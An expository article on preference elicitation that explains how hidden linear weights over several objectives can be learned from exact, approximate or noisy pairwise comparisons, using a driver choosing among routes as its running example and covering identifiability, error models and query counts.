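# Learning a hidden linear weighting of objectives from approximate pairwise comparisons

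## What does it mean to learn someone's weights from comparisons?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions, usually so that another person or a computer program can choose for them. One branch deals with people who care about several things at once and cannot put a number on how much each one matters, but can say which of two options they prefer. If they reach that preference by adding up the things they care about in fixed proportions, each answer gives some information about those proportions.

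Suppose a driver's objectives are travel time, safety and scenery. A navigation program scores each route from 0 to 1 on each objective, with higher always better, so a fast route scores high on travel time. The three scores in a fixed order form a vector, which is the only information about the route used to learn the weights. Similarly, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a transplant policy by six scores, including survival on the waiting list and the distance a donor heart travels, with the sign of the distance reversed because less is better.

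The driver's weights, written w*, are hidden non-negative numbers, one for each of the k objectives. The linear utility of an option x is the inner product w*·x, which is the sum of the option's scores, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for time, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for scenery.

| Route | Time | Safety | Scenery | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
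| Coast road | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| Back road | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.52 |

The weights work as exchange rates between objectives. For this driver, a tenth of a point of time is worth a quarter of a point of scenery. A good score on one objective can always make up for a bad score on another, which Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, call the compensatory meaning of weights. A driver who refuses all routes below some level of safety, however well they score on the other objectives, has no weights in this sense.

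Whether real people weigh objectives in fixed proportions is an empirical question, but there is a practical reason to start with that assumption. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without some such structure, when the learner knows only that people prefer more of each objective, finding the best option for just two people together can take communication that grows exponentially with k.

### A comparison as a cut

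In each comparison, the driver sees two options, x and y, and says which is better. The driver prefers x when w*·x is larger than w*·y, or equivalently when w*·(x − y) is positive. The answer reveals the sign of that number but not its size.

Subtracting the coast road from the motorway gives (0.5, −0.1, −0.7). A driver who picks the motorway therefore has weights that satisfy 0.5w₁ − 0.1w₂ − 0.7w₃ > 0. The weights that make the left side zero form a plane through the origin, perpendicular to x − y, and the driver's choice places w* on one side of it.

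Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes none of these signs, so the weights are usually scaled to add up to 1. With three objectives, the possible weights then fill a triangle whose corners represent drivers who care about only one of time, safety or scenery. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, draw this triangle and show a comparison as a straight line across it. The weight space is the part of the triangle consistent with all the answers so far. In the example, the choice of the motorway leaves about 35% of the triangle, around the time corner. This excludes equal weights, since a driver with equal weights would have taken the coast road. If the driver next prefers the coast road to the back road, about 22% is left. Asking about the motorway and the back road after that would add no information,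 because the answer follows from the two already given.

### Exact, approximate and random answers

The cut is this clean only if the driver's comparisons are exact. In an exact comparison, the driver always identifies the option with higher utility, however close the two are, and reports a tie only when the utilities are equal. Nobody answers this accurately, but the model is useful because it separates the number of cuts needed from the effects of human error.

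An approximate comparison is reliable only when the two utilities differ by more than a threshold τ. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people recognise this limit, so they state a preference when the gap is above τ and otherwise answer "indistinguishable". With τ at 0.05, our driver can tell the motorway from the coast road (a gap of 0.08) but not the coast road from the back road (0.04). An answer of "indistinguishable" is still informative, because it confines w* to a thin slab around the plane. Zilberstein and colleagues also allow for people who may state a preference when the gap is τ or less and get it wrong. A vote for x then shows only that w*·(x − y) is no lower than −τ. Their participants could also press a third button, "too close to call".

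A threshold makes the overall size of the weights matter. Doubling all the weights doubles every gap in utility, so a driver with larger weights notices smaller differences between routes. Shao and colleagues leave the overall size of w* free so that people can differ in how small a difference they notice.

In the random-error model any answer can be wrong, and the chance of a wrong answer rises towards one half as the two utilities approach each other. The usual version is the Bradley–Terry or logistic model, in which the probability that the person prefers x is

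1 / (1 + exp(−w*·(x − y)/σ)),

where σ measures how erratic the person is. With σ at 0.1, the driver picks the motorway over the coast road 69% of the time, and the coast road over the back road 60% of the time. Thurstone's model uses a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Under either, no single answer rules any weights out. It only makes some of them less likely.

People seem to be less consistent when two options are nearly tied. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people judge language models' replies, had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply again in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one "much better", and in 58.6% of the pairs where they had called it "slightly better". Both the threshold model and the random-error model predict a difference in this direction.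 But a sharp threshold also predicts that strong preferences will nearly always hold, and about a quarter of them did not. This favors the random-error model, though ten people is a small sample.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add another answer, "incomparable", for a person who sees that each option is better on some objective and declines to trade one objective for another. Someone with fixed weights never needs this answer, because a weighted sum either ranks two options or makes them equal. Under the linear model, "I can't decide" therefore has to mean a near tie, whereas Drago and colleagues treat it as a sign that there is no single exchange rate between the objectives.

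### Who picks the pairs, and from what

In passive learning the pairs come from elsewhere, such as a log of past choices, while in active learning the learner chooses them. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes active learning as a loop: design a pair of products, record which one the person prefers, and use the answers so far to design the next pair. Ge and colleagues show that, even with error-free answers, a learner given pairs from some sources can never determine the weights, however many pairs it receives, while a learner that can construct its own pairs can get arbitrarily close to them.

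The options allowed in a question also matter. Zilberstein and colleagues ask about hypothetical results that no existing transplant policy need achieve, and a navigation program could likewise ask about an imaginary route. Inventing options lets the learner choose where each question divides the set of possible weights, though critics say people cannot make sense of such questions. *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (2025) instead studies the case where the learner may compare only options from a fixed list of N, as in most real choices among routes, flats or job applicants.

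Options can also vary in fewer ways than there are objectives. If every route's scenery score is exactly half its safety score, routes differ in only two independent directions, even though there are three objectives. The number of independent directions is the intrinsic dimension, d, which is never larger than k. People's weights can also have a low intrinsic dimension, if everyone's weights are mixtures of a few common patterns.

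### What counts as success

Suppose one program estimates the driver's weights as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and another as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The weight error is the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), after both sets are put on the same scale. Both programs have a weight error of 0.14, but the first ranks the three routes as the driver does, while the second wrongly ranks the coast road first.

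Predicting further answers correctly is therefore a different goal from estimating the weights with small error. Ge and colleagues measure prediction error as the probability that the estimated and true utilities order a new pair differently, when that pair is drawn from the same source as the earlier ones. They count errors against the person's true preference rather than the person's answer, which may be mistaken.

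The driver only wants a good route, so a small decision loss is more useful to them than accurate weights. Decision loss is the utility lost by taking the option that the estimated weights recommend instead of the true best one. The first program recommends the motorway, which loses no utility, while the second recommends the coastal route, which loses 0.08. Shao and colleagues aim for a small decision loss and do not require accurate weights. But accurate weights are useful when nobody yet knows what the options will be. Zilberstein and colleagues want their weights to remain valid as changes in donor supply and clinical practice alter the set of achievable policies.

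Guarantees for all three goals usually take one form: after n comparisons the error is at most ε, except with probability δ.

### Why not ask for the numbers?

Shao and colleagues observe that the problem would be easy if the driver could state the weights, but stated weights are hard to interpret. Suppose the driver says that time counts for half, and time is scored from 0 for the slowest route to 1 for the fastest. The weight on that score should be small if the two routes are five minutes apart and large if they are two hours apart. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which people did not make this adjustment when they rated importance directly. They adjusted more, but still too little, when the method had them judge trade-offs or the value of a swing from the worst score to the best. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges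 on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports the same shortfall with two methods. A comparison can avoid the ambiguity by showing actual quantities, such as minutes. The transplant study did this by converting its scores back into years, miles and percentages for the screen.

Comparing was also faster and less prone to error than scoring in all seven tasks that Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran for *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* Each task had 100 online workers, some of whom gave numbers while the others compared pairs. For distances between cities, the workers who compared were wrong 17% of the time, while those who gave numbers put the pairs in the wrong order 46% of the time. Most of the tasks had a right answer, unlike preferences. The two closest to matters of taste were rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results. In these,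 "error" meant disagreement among the workers, and the gaps were narrower, at 29% for comparing against 31% for scoring with taglines, and 22% against 27% with search results.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap when 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work of three deliberately different qualities. The ranking from their comparisons had a correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, against 0.150 for detailed scoring sheets. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a scoring sheet. The lawyers may have partly relied on length as a shortcut, because the better work was also longer. A follow-up that reversed the lengths suggested that about two thirds of their above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length.

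Comparisons are easier to make than scores, but each can carry less information, since a score out of 100 can take a hundred values and a comparison only two. In the analysis of Shah and colleagues, comparing works better than scoring when its errors are sufficiently smaller. Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more when comparing (0.795 against 0.697 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), but their comparisons could show only that one painting was better than another, which is enough to pick the best option on a list but not to tell whether a painting is good.

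Choosing between options may itself distort the weights. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found in 1988 that people favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose between two options than when they adjust one to match the other. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* builds on this finding, and *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that telling options apart draws attention to the most important attribute, whereas making them equal does not. Weights learned from comparisons may therefore exaggerate the driver's main concern. Matching does not provide a neutral standard for correcting them, because Sun and colleagues found, with 336 participants, that the weights it produces depend on which attribute the questioner uses as the reference.

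### Origins

Decision analysts studied this problem first, and Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book on multi-attribute utility set out the matching procedure that Sun and colleagues were still testing fifty years later. Market researchers developed conjoint analysis in the same decade. They show consumers products that differ in price and features, and infer from the responses what each feature is worth. In the 2010s, researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward) turned to comparisons because a good reward is hard to write by hand. Wilson and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of trajectories in 2012, and in 2017 Sadigh and colleagues had the learner construct the robot movements to be compared. This approach then spread to language models, where people compare two replies. Most of this work assumes that errors are random, typically following the Bradley–Terry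 model. In 2023 Shao and colleagues combined explicit objectives and hidden non-negative weights with a threshold instead of random error. The number of questions their method needs grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives.

Their formulation assumes that the learner knows the objectives and every option's score on each of them, and that only the weights are hidden. This assumption holds unless a result explicitly drops it. It is a strong assumption, because somebody has to draw up the list of objectives, as Zilberstein and colleagues did with the help of clinical experts, and a missing objective causes errors that nobody notices. If the driver also dislikes tolls and no score records them, the program will attribute each toll-avoiding choice to time, safety or scenery, and get those weights wrong.

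## What can comparisons reveal about the weights, and what can they not?

Even when the list of objectives is complete and the driver answers unlimited questions, two different sets of weights can produce the same answers, and then no method can determine which set is the driver's. Data identify the weights when only one set fits, and partially identify them when several sets fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) adds that, in practice, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if all the sets that fit lead to the same decision.

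### Scale and missing directions

Exact comparisons cannot distinguish weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) from (5, 3, 2), and Skalse and colleagues prove that such comparisons always leave the scale of the weights undetermined. The scale does not affect which route a program picks for one driver, because both sets of weights give the same route the highest utility. But if the program adds up the utilities of two passengers, the passenger with the larger weights would decide nearly every trip.

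The second limit is that comparisons cannot reveal the weights along directions in which the options never differ. Suppose again that every route's scenery score is half its safety score. Any difference between two routes has the form (a, b, b/2), and the vector (0, 1, −2) is at right angles to all of these differences, because b − 2(b/2) = 0. Adding any multiple of that vector to the weights therefore changes no answer. For example, adding a tenth of it turns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) into (0.5, 0.4, 0), and both give a gap of 0.5a + 0.4b. The comparisons therefore cannot distinguish a driver who likes scenery from one who ignores it. Requiring nonnegative weights narrows the range a little, but the scenery weight could still be anything from 0 to 0.8.

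The ambiguity is harmless as long as routes keep to the pattern, but it can change the choice when one doesn't. Suppose a new road through a port scores 0.5 for time, 0.9 for safety and 0.1 for scenery, and the alternative scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.35. The alternative scores higher under the true weights (0.58 to 0.54), but the port road scores higher under the weights that ignore scenery (0.61 to 0.58).

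Comparisons among a short list of options may leave a wide range of weights possible, even when the options vary in every direction. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example with a safe move worth 0 and a risky move that has an even chance of winning r or losing 10. Anyone with a positive r prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, so comparisons of these three results cannot distinguish an r of 1 from an r of 100. But the risky move is worth taking only if r is above 10. Comparing the gambles themselves would help, and Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between all possible gambles determine the utilities up to scale and an added constant.

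### When one option always wins

The passive learner in Ge and colleagues' impossibility proof receives only pairs in which one option, x, beats the other, y, on every objective. Since the weights w* are non-negative, w*·(x − y) is always positive, so the answer is the same whatever the weights are.

The rest of the proof shows that no algorithm can avoid this. Suppose one person cares only about time, with weights (1, 0, 0), and another cares only about safety, with weights (0, 1, 0). Both people generate identical data, so an algorithm's estimate has the same distribution whichever of them is answering. Their weights are √2 apart, so no estimate can be closer than √2/2 to both. The probabilities of landing that close to each person's weights therefore add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is at most 1/2. For that person, the squared weight error is at least 1/2 with probability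 at least 1/2, regardless of the number of answers.

The theorem is stated for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, which is too broad. The proof works for values below one half, but the claim is false for ε near 1, because always guessing equal weights keeps the squared error at or below 1 − 1/k. The version for values below one half still rules out a general guarantee for passive learning.

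Predicting the person's answers is much easier than recovering the weights. Ge and colleagues show that about (k + log 1/δ)/ε exact examples, drawn from any source of pairs, are enough to predict all but a fraction ε of further answers on pairs from that source. With three objectives and both ε and δ at 0.05, this comes to 120 examples, times a constant. The guarantee holds because weights that are often wrong on such pairs would almost certainly have contradicted one of the examples. If one option in each pair is better on every objective, any weights predict perfectly. But the guarantee does not extend to other kinds of pair, so a program trained on such data could predict every answer there correctly and still be unable to predict whether the driver prefers the motorway or the coast road.

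A learner that builds its own pairs can avoid the problem by making the driver trade one objective for another. Suppose it offers 0.4 more time score for 0.4 less safety, with scenery unchanged. The driver accepts, so time has more weight than safety. The driver then refuses 0.3 more time for 0.6 less safety, so time has less than twice the weight of safety. Finally, the driver accepts 0.4 more time for 0.6 less safety, so the ratio is between 1.5 and 2 (the true ratio is 1.67). Ge and colleagues' algorithm runs a similar search along k − 1 axes, where k is the number of objectives, because the overall scale of the weights is arbitrary. The algorithm must be able to find or invent an option with the scores needed for each question.

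Passive data, such as a log of past choices, are sufficient if their cuts keep falling close to w* from every side. Otherwise, collecting more of the same pairs will not help, and different pairs have to be compared.

### What mistakes can reveal

A person who makes random mistakes can reveal more about their weights than one who never does. The table shows three pairs in which one route is better on every objective. The last column assumes logistic errors with σ = 0.1.

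| Lead in time, safety, scenery | Utility gap | Exact driver picks the better route | Erratic driver picks the better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.20 | 100% | 88% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.16 | 100% | 83% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.14 | 100% | 80% |

Unlike the exact driver's answers, the erratic driver's are useful for learning the weights, because under the logistic model the log odds of choosing x equal w*·(x − y)/σ. The three frequencies give log odds of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4, and so three equations in three unknowns. Their only solution is w*/σ = (5, 3, 2), and scaling this to add up to 1 returns the true weights. The frequencies cannot separate the size of the weights from σ, since doubling both would produce the same percentages. Recovering the weights this way still requires pairs whose differences x − y span k independent directions.

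Skalse and colleagues likewise find that comparisons with logistic errors leave less ambiguity than exact ones. They caution that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the errors and on unlimited data. Both conditions are hard to meet. Telling 83% from 80% with any confidence takes more than a thousand answers to each question, and few people would give a thousand independent answers to the same question.

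Comparisons can reveal the order of the weights even if nobody knows the curve that links the gap to the frequency. As long as larger gaps produce fewer mistakes, the order of the percentages in the table shows that time outweighs safety and safety outweighs scenery. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) studies this case for language models, without assuming any particular form for the curve. The comparisons then can't reveal the scale of the utilities, because stretching the curve can cancel out stretching the utilities. The frequencies alone reveal only the order of the gaps, but the gaps must also add up, so the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. Kallus proves that, with at least three options and varied enough comparisons, the order and this constraint are enough to recover the utilities up to scale and an added constant.

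### When the assumed error model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask when the usual Bradley–Terry assumption is justified and what preference learning recovers when it isn't.

The model fits when each option has a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B equal h(A)/h(B). Odds must therefore multiply: if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A has to beat C by 6 to 1. One way to guarantee this is to draw the winners and losers independently, for example by taking good replies from one language model and bad replies from another. Any choice frequencies that fit the model could have been produced this way. If someone instead makes each winner by editing the loser, the two are no longer independent and the model may be wrong.

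The main theorem says what a maximum-likelihood fit (the one that makes the observed answers most probable) is doing in either case. For each pair, let p be the true probability that the first option wins and q the probability under the fitted model. Apart from constants, the fit minimises the average over pairs of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

with each pair counted as often as it appears in the data. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when q equals p. If the model is right, the fit therefore recovers the true probabilities for the pairs that people compared. If it is wrong, the fit settles on the nearest Bradley–Terry model, and which one is nearest depends on which pairs people compared most.

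Pukdee and colleagues checked this on artificial data with two sets of choice probabilities. The first set fitted the model, and they distorted the second without changing the model's closest fit to it. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were close to the target for both sets, but the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the first and 6.6 for the second. The second error had fallen from 10.2 points with 128 comparisons, but more data cannot remove the part of it that comes from the model.

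The effect on the weights depends on the kind of mistake. The mildest is assuming the wrong curve for a person whose answers depend only on the utility gap. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, show that maximum likelihood still finds the weights up to scale, under certain conditions. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, state the key condition for the simpler method of least squares. For comparisons, it requires that among pairs with the same utility gap, the average difference in scores on each objective is proportional to the gap. The fit has to satisfy k equations, one per objective, and under this condition they all reduce to the same equation in one unknown, the scale. The wrong curve therefore distorts the scale but does not change the exchange rates between objectives.

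Normally distributed differences meet the condition, as do other distributions whose contours are ellipses. A lemma in *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models* (2023) implies that the direction can then be estimated without a curve, by multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 according to the answer, taking the average, and correcting for how the scores vary together. This works for exact answers too. But real options are often lopsided, for instance when fast routes have similar safety scores, and Duan and Li warn that the estimated direction may then be wrong no matter how much data there is.

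The damage is worse when the answers depend on something besides the utility gap. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who notice some differences more readily than others. A near-even split may then mean that two options are close in value or that an important difference is hard to see. One of Xing's examples applies directly to weights. Suppose route A scores 1 for safety and 0 for time, route B scores 0 for safety and 1 for time, and route C scores 0 on both. A driver gives safety a weight of 0.67 and time a weight of 0.33, but safety is hard to judge from a map. As a result, the driver chooses A in only 60% of comparisons with B and only 60% of comparisons with C, but chooses B over C in 88%.

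The majority answer is right for every pair. Yet if the three pairs come up equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives safety a weight of 0.47 and time 0.53, which wrongly ranks B above A. If the comparison of A with B makes up two thirds of the questions and the other two pairs a sixth each, the fit for the same driver gives safety 0.56 and time 0.44, which ranks A above B.

A more flexible model would not solve this. In Xing's model, the log odds equal a default tendency plus attention multiplied by the utility gap. If the default and the attention can both vary from pair to pair, any utilities can fit the data perfectly with suitable defaults. There is some evidence that the problem is real. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' replies, Xing found circular patterns that were too large to be sampling noise and that no single score per chatbot can produce.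 The simple model therefore fails there, though attention may not be the reason.

### When the objectives are hidden too

So far the learner has known every option's scores. If it has to learn the objectives as well as the weights, the ambiguity is much larger. Let A be any invertible k × k matrix. Then

w*·x = (A⁻ᵀw*)·(Ax),

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Replacing the scores x by Ax and the weights w* by A⁻ᵀw* leaves every utility the same, and therefore every answer, whether the person is exact or erratic.

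For example, the driver's weights of 0.5 for time, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for scenery are equivalent to weights of 0.5 for time, 0.5 for the average of safety and scenery, and 0.1 for half the amount by which safety exceeds scenery. The motorway's utility is 0.64 either way. A different matrix puts all the weight on a single objective, the driver's utility itself, so one person's comparisons can't show that there is more than one objective. Adding people with different weights still doesn't identify the objectives, because the same matrix can be applied to everyone.

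The identification theorem in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) covers only the estimation of weights, although the paper's stated aim is to infer hidden rewards with several components. The learner estimates the weights by logistic regression on the differences between options, and must already know those differences for each objective.

Allowing the answer "incomparable", as Drago and colleagues propose, reduces the ambiguity. In their model, the chance of a clear preference depends on the sum of the hidden objectives, and the chance of "incomparable" depends on how strongly the objectives conflict. With varied enough pairs, the learner can identify the sum. If there are two objectives, it can also recover them, except for which is which and how large their conflicts are. With three or more, infinitely many rotations and reflections of the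 objectives still fit the data equally well.

Another option is to ask about one objective at a time. The answer to "Which route is safer?" depends only on safety, not on how much weight the driver gives it.

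## How many exact answers are needed?

If the driver never makes a mistake and the learner may invent any route, the learner can choose where each answer cuts the weight space. The number of answers it needs then grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives, and only logarithmically with the desired accuracy.

### Why there is a minimum

As in the impossibility proof for passive learning, a learner cannot tell apart two drivers who give identical answers, and if their weights are more than 2ε apart, no single estimate is within ε of both. To guarantee a weight error of at most ε, the learner therefore needs at least as many possible sequences of answers as there are sets of weights in a packing, which is a collection whose members all lie more than 2ε from one another.

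Zilberstein and colleagues use a packing to find the minimum number of questions. Since the k weights add up to 1, they can vary in k − 1 independent directions, and a packing can hold at least c(1/ε)^(k−1) sets of weights, where c does not depend on ε. If each question has two possible answers, n questions allow at most 2ⁿ sequences. Therefore

2ⁿ ≥ c(1/ε)^(k−1), or n ≥ (k − 1) log₂(1/ε) + log₂ c.

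The minimum number of exact answers is of order k log(1/ε), because each answer carries at most one bit and halving the error takes k − 1 more bits. Zilberstein and colleagues show that two sets of weights a distance r apart give some option utilities that differ by at least r/√2, so the same order applies to learning accurate utilities.

If the driver can also report a tie, an answer can carry up to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. This lowers the bound by a little over a third, but an exact driver's ties hardly help in practice. Two utilities are exactly equal only for weights on the cut, which is a line and covers none of the triangle's area. Almost all drivers therefore never report a tie, and each of their answers still carries at most one bit.

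The constant c shrinks quickly as k grows. With six objectives and ε = 0.01, the main term is 33 questions, but including c lowers the minimum to 26. With many objectives, most possible sets of weights lie within about 1/√k of equal weights, so k log(1/ε) is a reasonable estimate of the minimum only when ε is well below 1/√k.

Better questions cannot beat this kind of minimum. In *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990) let the learner ask any yes/no question, including "Is your weight on time above one half?" Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover all the possibilities. They prove that a learner that makes no random choices needs log₂ N questions, rounded up, and that this many are enough. Allowing the learner to fail half the time saves only about one question.

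### Asking about one weight with a comparison

The driver cannot say whether the weight on time is above one half, but a comparison can ask the same thing indirectly. A route that scores t on every objective has a utility of t for every driver, because the weights add up to 1. A route that scores 1 for time and 0 for everything else has a utility of w₁. A driver who prefers the second route therefore has a w₁ above t. If e₁ stands for (1, 0, …, 0), the two routes differ by e₁ − t(1, …, 1), and

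w*·(e₁ − t(1, …, 1)) = w₁ − t.

This is a special case of a construction in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026). To cut the weight space along the plane α₁w₁ + … + αₖ₋₁wₖ₋₁ = b, the learner builds two options that differ by −b on the last objective and by αᵢ − b on each of the others. Setting α₁ = 1, the other α's to 0 and b = t gives the question about time.

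The binary search by Ge and colleagues runs along k − 1 perpendicular axes. It cuts the weight space halfway along the first axis, keeps the half that agrees with the answer, and repeats until the remaining length is at most 2ε/√(k − 1). Then it does the same along the next axis. At the end, w* lies inside a cube with k − 1 dimensions. The distance from the centre of the cube to a corner is

(√(k − 1)/2) × (2ε/√(k − 1)) = ε,

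so the centre has a weight error of at most ε. Each axis takes on the order of log(√k/ε) questions, which makes the total of order k log(√k/ε). This differs from the order of the minimum only by the √k inside the logarithm.

The proof allows each cut to miss the midpoint by up to a tenth of the remaining length, because the learner may only be able to approximate the option it wants. Each answer then removes at least two fifths of that length instead of half, so the learner needs at most about 36% more questions.

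### Fourteen questions for three weights

Suppose a driver's weights are 0.62 for time, 0.27 for safety and 0.11 for scenery. With three objectives, bisecting the weights directly is simpler than using perpendicular axes.

The first question sets t to 0.5 and compares a route scoring (1, 0, 0) with one scoring (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The difference is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and its inner product with the weights is 0.31 − 0.135 − 0.055 = 0.12. The driver prefers the first route, so w₁ is between 0.5 and 1.

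The second question sets t at 0.75, the midpoint of the remaining range. The difference is (0.25, −0.75, −0.75) and the inner product is −0.13, so the driver prefers the level route and w₁ is below 0.75. The third question sets t at 0.625, which gives a difference of (0.375, −0.625, −0.625) and an inner product of −0.005. The driver again prefers the level route, though only slightly, so w₁ is between 0.5 and 0.625.

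Four more questions finish the search for w₁, and seven questions of the form e₂ − t(1, 1, 1) find w₂ in the same way.

| Bisection | t for time | w₁ − t | Range left for w₁ | t for safety | w₂ − t | Range left for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | −0.23 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.625 | −0.005 | 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.375 | −0.105 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
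| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.0575 | 0.5625 to 0.625 | 0.3125 | −0.0425 | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | 0.0263 | 0.5938 to 0.625 | 0.2813 | −0.0113 | 0.25 to 0.2813 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | 0.0106 | 0.6094 to 0.625 | 0.2656 | 0.0044 | 0.2656 to 0.2813 |
| 7 | 0.6172 | 0.0028 | 0.6172 to 0.625 | 0.2734 | −0.0034 | 0.2656 to 0.2734 |

Halving a range of width 1 seven times leaves a width of 1/128, so fourteen questions locate the time and safety weights to within 1/128 each. Subtracting these from 1 puts the scenery weight between 0.102 and 0.117. The middle of each range for time and safety gives an estimate of (0.621, 0.270, 0.109), with a weight error of 0.0013. For other drivers the error could be as large as 0.0096.

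Fourteen questions is almost the fewest possible. The possible pairs (w₁, w₂) fill a triangle with an area of 1/2, and the final square has an area of 1/16,384. Covering the triangle takes at least 8,192 (2¹³) such squares, so no method can guarantee this precision with fewer than thirteen questions. Thirteen would have been enough for this driver, because the eighth question, whether w₂ was above 0.5, was redundant. The first answer had already shown that w₁ was above 0.5, and the two weights can't sum to more than 1.

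Choosing each question based on earlier answers reduces the number of questions needed. A questionnaire written in advance with the same kind of question would need all 127 thresholds for each of the two weights, or 254 questions in total.

With more objectives, each weight must be narrowed to a smaller range, because the errors in all the other weights can add up in the last one. Bisecting the weights directly takes log₂(√(k(k − 1))/(2ε)) questions, rounded up, for each of k − 1 weights. The next table compares the total with a minimum found by dividing the volume of the weight space by the volume of a ball of radius ε.

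| Objectives | Minimum for ε = 0.01 | Bisection for ε = 0.01 | Minimum for ε = 0.001 | Bisection for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 22 |
| 6 | 26 | 45 | 42 | 60 |
| 10 | 42 | 81 | 72 | 117 |

In all these cases, bisection uses less than twice the minimum number of answers. Making the weights ten times as accurate takes only three or four more answers per weight. By contrast, in the guarantee for passive learning, making predictions ten times as accurate takes about ten times as many answers.

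The guaranteed maximum number of questions also depends on how the learner bisects the weight space. Wei and colleagues cut through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the space, and their maximum grows roughly as the square of k. For six objectives and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 235 questions, although the procedure may finish much sooner.

Chen, Hassani and Karbasi (2016), in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting*, bisect angles instead of weights. They were looking for the boundary between two classes of data, which is mathematically the same problem. For the driver, their method first finds the weight of safety relative to time, using questions that leave scenery unchanged. It then treats that mixture of time and safety as a single objective and finds its weight relative to scenery. With k objectives this takes k − 1 searches. The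 total error can reach 5(k − 1) times the error of one search, so each search has to be finer, and the number of questions is again of order k log(k/ε). One advantage for a human respondent is that questions in the first search change only two objectives, whereas questions that use the difference e₁ − t(1, …, 1) change all of them at once.

### What the count depends on

These counts assume that the learner can build any option it needs. The driver's first question included a route with the best possible speed and the worst possible safety and scenery, and there may be no real road like that. Wei and colleagues point out that the learner can make a pair more natural without moving the cut, by adding the same scores to both options or multiplying both by the same positive number. For example, routes scoring (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.6) look more ordinary and make the same cut as the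 first question, but the utility gap between them is 0.048 instead of 0.12. A driver who always answers exactly can still choose correctly, but a real driver may find the choice harder.

Scores that look reasonable can still be hard to turn into an option. Ge and colleagues note that if the scores are linear functions of an option's features, linear programming can find features that produce the required scores. They acknowledge that this step is challenging for language models, where the option is a piece of text. They reply to critics who say that people cannot make sense of invented options by pointing out that other researchers have generated informative artificial texts for training classifiers. That work shows such texts can be written, but it doesn't show that people can say which of two they prefer.

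In *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) study how to sort items into two classes with a linear rule. They call unrestricted questions "unrealistic in many contexts", partly because a question about an invented item may have no sensible answer. But a learner that can only ask about items on a fixed list may, in the worst case, have to ask about every one.

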